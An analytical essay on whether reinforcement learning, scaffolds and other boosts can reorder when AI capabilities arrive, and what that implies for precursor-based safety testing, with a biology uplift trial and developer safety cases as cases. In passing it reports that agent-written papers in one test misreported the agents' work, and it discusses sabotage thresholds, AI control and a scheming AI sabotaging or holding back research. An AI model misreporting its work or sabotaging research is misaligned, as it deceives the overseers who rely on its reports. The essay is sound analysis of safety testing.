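Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might only make the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models were clearly better when k was 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems.

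In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each problem with probability 0.05 per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model solves more than eight times as many problems on one attempt, but the base model solves more when each gets 24 or more attempts. In this example, training made no new problems solvable, and the model lost the ability to solve 30% of those it could solve before. Training made the model produce its most promising kinds of solution much more often and stop producing the others.

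Training also changed the order of difficulty, although it created no new ability. All the problems were equally hard for the base model, but after training most were fairly easy and the rest were impossible. If one of the impossible problems had started out slightly easier than the others, training would have moved it behind problems that used to be harder. Training can therefore change the order whichever side of this dispute is right, but whether forecasters can predict the change depends on which side is. If training only concentrates ability, they can run a base model on a task thousands of times to see whether training could bring that task forward. If training creates ability, the next task a model learns could be one on which the base model always fails.

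Critics have objected that a correct answer may be a lucky one. Many mathematics problems have a short number as the answer, which a model with hundreds of attempts can reach by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues counted only correct answers whose reasoning another AI model also judged correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts.

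Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many times they ran it. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, longer training did little to widen the range of problems it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues would predict.

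Experiments with artificial tasks help reconcile these results because researchers can control what a model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. Afterwards, the model could apply longer chains than it had practised. Reinforcement learning on single operations didn't produce this skill. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when the training tasks were hard for the model but still within its reach.

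Most likely, reinforcement learning can create new abilities by combining ones a model already has but struggles to create them from nothing. If so, it could move a composite task ahead of many unrelated tasks in the order, but rarely ahead of the task's own parts. All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. Companies now spend much more on reinforcement learning for frontier models, which may therefore gain more new ability than the experiments suggest.

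Testing a base model many times is still a useful guide, but rare successes take many attempts to find. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is practical for a mathematics problem with an answer key, but not for a research project that someone has to read.

### Do the gains spread?

Gains confined to the trained tasks would change the order much more than gains that spread evenly. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how far gains spread between easy and hard questions of the same type. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. They then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model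 on one group and tested it on the other nine.

When questions were grouped by difficulty, training on one group helped most on neighbouring groups and less on those further away. On a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its scores fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. On a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest group lowered scores on easy questions below those of the untrained model. Results were broadly similar across the seven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. On school mathematics, however, gains carried over to other groups moderately for one family of models and hardly at all for the other.

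Training can disturb the order even within one subject, since practice on hard questions can raise scores on those and lower them on easy ones. This may not apply to reinforcement learning, though, because Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on example answers. They cite two earlier reinforcement learning studies with opposite results. In one, training on easy tasks alone could beat training on all tasks, and in the other, training on the hardest examples worked best.

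The same study contains some evidence for a shared order. The researchers estimated the difficulty of the questions from the results of thousands of older models, and they also tested a newer family, Qwen3, whose results were not used in those estimates. Qwen3's accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.

Gains seem to spread less well from checkable subjects to matters of judgment. Greenblatt's impression is that AI's "taste", its sense of what is worth doing and whether a result is good, improves much more slowly than its general skill as an agent. Redwood Research suggests that taste comes from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. Pretraining may be advancing two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole, in which case judgment would keep falling further behind coding. Successive OpenAI models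 improved greatly on the non-numerical questions in the business-school cases, which is evidence against this pattern, but nobody outside the company knows whether those gains spread from checkable tasks or came from training on similar questions.

Developers can also try to make open-ended tasks checkable by writing a list of criteria for a good answer and having another AI model mark each attempt against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on questions in medicine and science, and got better results than when the marking model gave only an overall score. The criteria take a lot of work to write but can be reused for millions of attempts, so a task with good criteria could come earlier in the order, much as mathematics did.

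Reinforcement learning trains the model to satisfy the grader. The lists of conditions that Welleck collected would be well suited to such rewards, but most of the papers that agents wrote for that test misreported what the agents had done. A grader that read only the paper, without checking it against the experiment records, could reward the fabrication along with the science.

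## How long does each route take, and does faster progress leave time for it?

A prompt, a scaffold or a round of reinforcement learning can let models do a task sooner, but people need time to prepare these boosts, and models keep improving in the meantime. If models master the easier task before the boost for the harder one is ready, the order stays the same. The faster the frontier (the best capability of any model at a given date) rises, the less time people have to change the order.

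### What each route takes

Developers rarely publish how long this work takes, but they do publish release dates, and Epoch AI scores most major releases on its capabilities index. Comparing the dates and scores of pairs of related models gives a rough estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most informative case because it released models from before and after reinforcement learning and published the computing cost.

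| Route | Documented case | Time | Cost | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Asking models to reason step by step | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | About 32 months, until OpenAI's o1-preview did it unprompted |
| More computation per answer | GPT-5.4 Pro, 2.1 points above GPT-5.4 | None (same-day release) | A higher price per answer | 7 weeks, until GPT-5.5 |
| New scaffold | METR fitting a scaffold to a new model | Part of an evaluation that takes at least 1 to 2 weeks | Mostly staff time | Until the next model, when METR chooses again |
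| Fine-tuning | s1, an academic model trained on 1,000 worked solutions | 26 minutes of training, plus choosing the examples | About 7 processor-hours | Under 3 months, until the next generation of the model it was built on |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1, 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3 | 25 days after V3 | About $294,000 | About 6 months, until models that answer without long reasoning caught up |
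| New pretraining run | DeepSeek-V3, 8.5 points above V2 | Nearly 8 months after V2 | About $5.6 million | 16 months as the base of DeepSeek's main models |

The gap between two releases can understate how long the work took, because the work can start before the first release. DeepSeek used an early R1 model to help train V3, so its reinforcement learning was under way before V3 came out. Its cost figures cover only the computing for the final runs, not salaries or failed experiments. R1 also trained largely on mathematics and code, where answer keys and tests are easy to find. A company that has to build its training environments from scratch (the tasks, the software they run in and the automatic checks) will need longer, but little public evidence shows how much longer. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released K2 Thinking 117 days after Kimi K2, and it scored 5.5 points higher.

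Extra computation was the fastest route to higher scores, but the lead it gave was among the shortest. OpenAI's ordinary models matched GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks and GPT-5.4 Pro after seven. These gains are about as large as the margins of error on the scores, so the exact number of weeks means little. OpenAI could also apply the same method again, as it did with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 3 points above GPT-5.5.

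A new pretraining run is the slowest route, and it isn't always the largest source of gains. DeepSeek's models went from 133 points to 146 in the year after V3 appeared, all on the same base model with some additional pretraining. That was a bigger rise than from V2 to V3.

These gains are in an average score across many benchmarks, so they show how much each route can improve performance and how quickly, but not whether it changed the order in which capabilities arrived.

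### Two conditions for a swap

Suppose the frontier rises r points a year. Task A becomes feasible once the frontier has risen a points from today, and task B, which is harder, once it has risen b points. Someone starts work today on a boost that will take w years to prepare and will add g points on B but none on A.

Task A arrives after a/r years. With the boost, B needs a rise of only b − g points, but the boost can't help before it exists. B therefore arrives after

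max(w, (b − g)/r)

years, or after b/r years without the boost if that is sooner. B comes before A only if both of these hold:

g > b − a

w < a/r

The first condition is the earlier rule that a task-specific gain must exceed the difference in difficulty. The second is that the boost must be ready before A arrives. The speed of progress affects only the second condition.

If a = 7, b = 10, g = 4 and w = 4 months, the 4-point boost exceeds the 3-point difference in difficulty, so the first condition holds at any speed.

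| Rise of the frontier | A arrives | B without the boost | B with the boost | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.1 months | B |
| 20 points a year | 4.2 months | 6.0 months | 4.0 months | B, barely |
| 28 points a year | 3.0 months | 4.3 months | 4.0 months | A |

At 28 points a year, A arrives a month before the boost is ready. The boost brings B forward by only about nine days, because general progress has almost reached B by then.

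The second condition is the same as w × r < a, so the frontier must rise by less than a points while people prepare the boost. In this example, the swap fails if the frontier rises by more than 21 points a year.

Fast progress therefore rules out slow routes mainly for tasks that are already close. If A were 28 points away, models would take a year to reach it even at the faster rate, longer than any of the times in the table of routes. But a boost finished early has to keep working until models reach B, and the last column of that table suggests that many wouldn't. Developers would have to rebuild the boost for newer models or finish it just before it is needed.

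### How fast is the frontier rising?

According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rate increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

The latest scores suggest faster progress. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and by November the record was 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. A rise of 11.5 points in five months is about 28 points a year. But this rate is based on only two scores, each uncertain by about 3 points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 39. Epoch's earlier trend line, extended to early November, gives 168, and the new record is at about the top of its 90% range.

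METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Epoch's rate of 14 points a year would rise to about 20 with a factor of 1.4 and about 27 with a factor of 1.9. The swap in the example happens at 20 points a year but not at 27.

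A burst of progress can also be temporary. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives several possible reasons for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. The company had been behind on the index and may have caught up. It may also have increased its training computation unusually sharply, which brings later capabilities forward but is hard to repeat. In either case, a forecaster who extrapolates from the jump will set r too high and wrongly conclude that slower routes have no time to work.

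### Leads measured in months

Some advantages save a fixed amount of time, however fast AI progresses. If an organisation finishes its security review and signs its contracts in advance, it might start using AI for task B a month earlier. That month is equivalent to r/12 points, which is 1.2 points at 14 points a year and 2.3 points at 28.

Faster progress makes such a lead more likely to change which capability people start using first. The 3 points between A and B take 2.6 months at 14 points a year and 1.3 months at 28. If A and B normally face the same delay in adoption, cutting B's by two months puts B into use first at the faster rate but not at the slower one. But faster progress gives technical boosts with long preparation times less chance to matter.

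### Time-horizon gaps as waiting times

Differences in time horizon convert into months in a similar way. If models have a longer horizon on one kind of task than on another, the wait until the shorter horizon reaches the longer one's present length is

months = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × months per doubling

The table uses two doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, about seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. It also uses an intermediate doubling time of four months.

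| Difference in horizon | Doublings | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long again | 0.58 | 4.1 months | 2.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Twentyfold | 4.3 | 30 months | 17 months | 13 months |

Greenblatt estimates that AI has a twentyfold advantage on software projects that are easy to check, and converts this to 15 months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months.

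A good scaffold might lengthen the horizon by half. When METR ran the same tasks in its old and new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old and 6.0 in the new. METR thinks the old scaffold and prompts suited that model slightly better. But the margins of error overlap heavily, and on METR's newer set of tasks the horizons were closer, at 6 minutes and 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer in the new software than in the old. A scaffold of this quality brings a task within reach a couple of months sooner, which is enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring tasks but not to close a twentyfold gap.

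The capabilities index and the time horizon agree fairly well. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A 50% longer horizon would correspond to about 3 points, and a twentyfold gap to about 22. The relationship may have changed since the launch.

Errors in the horizons carry over into the waiting times. If the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered affected only one of two kinds of task, the waiting time would be wrong by 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is nearly five months, twice the time the scaffold saves. An error that affected both kinds equally would cancel out.

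### Where the arithmetic can fail

The first condition subtracts scores, which may not mean much if the scale can only rank models, as Lewis argues. A ranking is still enough to show whether models with the boost can do B at a lower level of general capability than models need for A. But nobody can observe this in advance, so a forecaster has to measure the boost on today's models and assume it will be worth as much on later ones.

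The frontier also rises in jumps. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set new records on Epoch's index, one every seven and a half weeks on average. In the example, at 14 points a year, boosted B becomes feasible less than four weeks before A, so one new model could easily make both tasks feasible on the same day.

The rate of progress also varies by task. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI examined four measures of progress. Three of them (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score) jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.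 Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed an acceleration. If A is a task of this kind, there may be more time to prepare a boost for B than the index implies.

### If AI does the preparation

Automated research could speed up both the frontier and the routes. Faster general progress may change the order if preparation doesn't speed up as much. If automated research doubled r and halved w, the frontier would rise by the same amount during the preparation as before, so the order would be the same as at the slower pace. In the example, a boost that took two months instead of four would put B first again at 28 points a year, at 2.6 months against 3.0 for A.

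AI already seems to account for much of the faster progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's figures that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

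Writing software is the most automated part of AI research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, but others at METR disagree.

Scaffolds and training environments are mostly software, so this should make them faster to build. To keep the swap at 28 points a year, the preparation in the example has to fall from four months to under three. Agents that made the coding eight times as fast would be enough, provided nothing else changed and coding had taken up at least 29% of the original four months.

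The remaining work is harder to automate. Someone has to decide which tasks are worth training on and make sure a model can't pass them by cheating. Designing an evaluation involves the same work, and Newsroom America reported that none of the evaluation designs AI produced for METR proved useful. Flawed designs may matter less in training, since a company can generate thousands of environments and throw away the bad ones.

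METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model take about a day in theory, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to fit the scaffold, restart runs when the software breaks, and repair faulty tasks. AI helps flag runs in which the model may have cheated, but several people then review them.

Computing time is another limit. Faster coding doesn't shorten a pretraining run that occupies thousands of processors for two months. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this hasn't held companies back much so far, and that a twofold speed-up from more research labour already rules out the strongest claims about a computing shortage. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. If it does, preparation that is mostly programming should speed up more than general progress, and task-specific boosts would be more likely to change the order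 in which capabilities arrive.

AI could also take over the judgment. EconoTimes reported that, as of October 2026, AI had not independently carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks. But Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. With such AI, preparation might take little longer than the computing.

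Companies can start on all of this earlier than anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased internal models are counted. A company can begin building a boost as soon as it has such a model, while outsiders have to wait for the release. If they wait two months, they finish a four-month project six months after the company got the model, which is when A arrives at 14 points a year.

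## What follows for safety tests and for choosing which capabilities come first?

Safety testers can rarely test a dangerous capability directly. They wouldn't let a model help build a biological weapon, for example, so they give it an easier, related task, called a precursor, and use the result to infer whether it could help build one. This inference relies on capabilities arriving in order of difficulty. Other people hope to change the order so that AI can defend against a threat before it can create one. The easier it is to change the order, the weaker the evidence from a precursor test.

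### What a failed precursor proves

The argument has three steps:

1. The precursor is easier than the dangerous task for every model, including this one.
2. This model fails the precursor, even with the best prompts, tools and computing budget that an attacker could give it.
3. Therefore this model can't do the dangerous task.

Step 1 assumes a fixed order for only one pair of tasks, and the precursor need not be the easier one for people. But testers can often judge which task is easier only from human experience, so in practice they may also assume that what is easier for people is easier for models. If they want to use the same precursor on next year's models, the order of the pair also has to hold under new training methods.

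Step 1 is strongest when the precursor is a necessary part of the dangerous task, because a model that can't do that part can't do the whole task by itself. An attacker may still get the missing part from a colleague or specialised software. The argument is weaker when the precursor only resembles the dangerous task and seems easier.

Differences in steepness can also make step 1 fail. Suppose the precursor has steepness 3 and difficulty 0, and the dangerous task has steepness 1 and difficulty 0.5. The precursor is easier by the usual measure, since models reach a 50% success rate on it first. But a model of ability −1 succeeds at the precursor 5% of the time and at the dangerous task 18% of the time. The curves cross at a success rate of 32%, below which the dangerous task is easier. An 18% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so testers need to know which task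 is easier at low success rates.

### Precursors and margins in developers' policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's capability thresholds and the protections for each. One threshold concerns misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects its first safety arguments for this threshold to be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations", and expects to add monitoring and other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

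Another threshold concerns AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because that field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and is easier to assess. In effect, Anthropic uses AI research as a precursor for the other fields, so a negative result is reassuring about weapons research only if AI would automate AI research before weapons research. Anthropic also suggests adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would trigger milder precautions.

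The safety case on sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims. The first, an inability claim, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

A precursor also stops being useful once a model passes it, because step 2 then fails and the argument no longer holds, whether or not the model can do anything dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Other kinds of evidence may be weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 case, found that the case did not adequately support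 its conclusion and that a survey on use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Developers use safety margins, though not always between two tasks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, "wider safety margin" refers to cybersecurity filters that block some harmless requests as a precaution.

The margin between two tasks would be measured in points on the capability scale. If a dangerous task becomes feasible 6 points above its precursor, developers have about five months' warning when models improve by 14 points a year, and about two and a half months when they improve by 28. But DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added 6.6 points in 25 days, so a single new model could pass both the precursor and the dangerous task. If someone develops a method that adds more than 6 points on the dangerous task alone, models will be able to do that task first, and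 developers will get no warning from the precursor.

### A laboratory test with novices

Biology is a good test of precursors because researchers have measured both written knowledge and real laboratory work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its written biology questions, and a model first beat them in 2024. AISI also found that models outperformed experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

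Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in.

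Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. So few people finished that the researchers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

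As testers would expect, models passed the written tests first, and help in the laboratory lagged behind. A model that failed the written tests would probably have been little use to a novice. But the trial models had already passed, and testers could tell almost nothing from their scores about how far away the laboratory capability was. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, compares passing such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well someone drives.

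The written tests may not measure an ability that a model needs to help novices. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. If novices need demonstrations most, a model that has mediocre test scores but provides good videos could help them more than one with excellent scores.

Experts also misjudged how hard the tasks would be for people. They thought growing cells would be hard, because beginners normally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence.

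Much of the models' trouble came from poor reasoning rather than from their inability to do physical work. They gave useful instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Newer models could well avoid those mistakes. AISI has since found that models can cut the time needed to design plasmids, the DNA rings biologists use to carry genes, from weeks to days, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also reports internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. The result from mid-2025 is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

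### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty". In November it came to the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2.

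*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November evidence at length. Most of that evidence came from teams working on difficult problems with the model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

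The model can't replace a leading specialist because that requires good judgement, which it lacks. This argument is stronger than one based on a task that merely seems easier, but it depends on how Anthropic defines the danger. The company revised the threshold in May 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways of developing a weapon. A team that already has one such expert could supply the judgement itself and use the model for everything else.

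Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold, but asks what score would have been high enough to cross it. Each model does modestly better than the last, and one day somebody will find a way around the remaining weaknesses. Mowshowitz is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". That doubt seems justified, because the exercise measures how good the model's judgement is now, and nobody knows how steeply judgement will improve with general capability, or whether a better scaffold could improve it sooner.

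The measurements are also limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, accepts Anthropic's conclusion but notes that it may depend on fewer than ten human experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, people had up to three hours and the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that this gave the people two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may not have measured the model's best performance, which step 2 requires.

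Anthropic doesn't rely only on its models being unable to do harm. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version open to everyone has strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use the other.

### Bringing protective capabilities forward

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose deliberately changing the order in which capabilities arrive. They want to speed up AI for forecasting and fact-checking, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for direct protection, such as safety research, information security and detecting dangerous pathogens. They argue that when AI is advancing quickly, even small boosts "could flip the ordering of key capabilities".

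They suggest four ways to do it. People can collect training data for a protective task and build reliable ways to score performance on it. They can write scaffolds or do other post-training work, which may be worthwhile even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as the boost comes at a critical time. They can persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to protective uses. And they can speed up adoption by improving interfaces and building trust, so that institutions are ready to use a capability as soon as it exists.

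Data, scaffolds and post-training can change the order in which two capabilities arrive only if the gain is large enough and comes in time, while faster adoption only saves a fixed amount of time.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect to gain only weeks or months on applications with obvious commercial value, but perhaps many months or years on neglected ones. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they list reasons why the effort might be futile, with replies:

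| Why the work may be futile | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Companies already take most of the good opportunities | Choose applications that the market rewards poorly |
| The work may only displace what companies would have done anyway | The market may take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary lead can matter |
| AI will soon make the same work trivially cheap | Choose work that AI will automate slowly, such as work that needs human input or slow biological experiments |
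| New systems may make the work unusable or unnecessary, as deep learning did with older translation software | Aim for the near future, or build things that outlast one model, such as good datasets |

Each of these replies is reasonable, but they are hard to act on together. Work that AI will be slow to automate also tends to take people a long time, so the dangerous capability may arrive before that work is finished. The advice to prefer datasets over scaffolds built for a particular model fits the evidence better, since METR chooses its scaffold again for each new model.

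Some of this work could also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the effect would be very small for something like negotiation tools. They accept that automating one kind of research may help automate others, and would consider that a drawback. They still prefer speeding up protective uses to slowing down dangerous ones, because anyone can start work on protective uses without waiting for others to agree.

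A later essay, Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), extends the argument from capabilities to their effects on society. If AI first improves how people find information and make decisions, they might handle a surge in AI research better than if the surge came first. The essay argues that this order may be "pretty malleable", and that people have studied it far less than the timing of advanced AI.

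### Restricting only the dangerous capabilities

The philosopher William MacAskill argues for encouraging some AI capabilities while restricting others in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Many proposals for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on all training above a certain amount of computation. MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. He would limit the monopoly to large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Automated AI research worries him most, because it could make every other capability arrive very quickly.

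Companies could still develop everything else. Governments would encourage the development of AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and negotiation through grants, prizes and promises to buy systems that meet a set standard. MacAskill thinks companies would accept this more readily than a general ban, and that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they shared in the benefits. He also thinks it could be enforced, because only a handful of companies could afford such large runs and inspectors could work inside those companies.

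The plan depends on whether capabilities can be developed separately. In Burnham's "deep" world, where one ability drives everything, a model good enough to advise governments would also be good at AI research, so banning one would mean banning both. The plan could work in the "contingent" world, where abilities are separate, but the evidence for that world is slight. MacAskill hopes for narrow superintelligence in the helpful fields, like that in chess and Go, but those games have rules that determine who won, and ethical deliberation has no such rules.

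MacAskill himself warns that the rules could miss a dangerous capability and that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. Fine-tuning can take less than an hour, as it did for s1, so the restriction would need to cover what people do with a model after its release.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

The proposals matter most for AI research, where AI could speed up work on safety or work on making models more capable. Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecast the order in which ten areas will progress ten times as fast as today because of AI. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, averaging personal judgements with ratings from three AI models, and gave each factor a weight:

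- quality of feedback, meaning how easily researchers can tell success from failure (2.5)
- how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power (2.5)
- how far the work is engineering rather than new insight (1.5)
- shortness of the tasks (1.0)
- companies' incentive to automate the work (0.5)
- how little a scheming AI could harm the work by sabotaging it or holding back (0.4)
- availability of data (0.2)

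The table shows the two most heavily weighted factors and the overall result. Higher scores mean that AI should speed up the area sooner.

| Research area | Side | Feedback | Labour, not computing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
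| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
| AI control (containing untrusted models) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Pretraining methods | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

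Four of the five capabilities areas come before every safety area. The exception is pretraining, where researchers need huge amounts of computing power to test an idea. The averages are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights, but changing most of them makes little difference to which side leads. Safety would catch up on average only if the weight on labour rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. Without the feedback factor, however, the averages would be almost equal, at about 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that safety work is harder to check.

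Adding up scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness, so safety research may be scored too highly. Alignment theory gets full marks for needing no computing power, but a million AI-written theories are little use if nobody can tell which are right. For capabilities research, a commenter objected that the forecast assumes little need for creativity, although breakthroughs such as the transformer came from new ideas. Wehner agreed that the forecast would matter less if progress came from outside the current approach. AI might also improve so fast that all ten areas speed up at almost the same time.

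### Protective work is harder to check

Reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can check, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to develop protective capabilities before dangerous ones. Companies can optimise scores for better scaffolds and cheaper training, but there are no such scores for wise policy advice or sound alignment theory. If everyone builds as many training environments as they can, dangerous capabilities are likely to improve more than protective ones.

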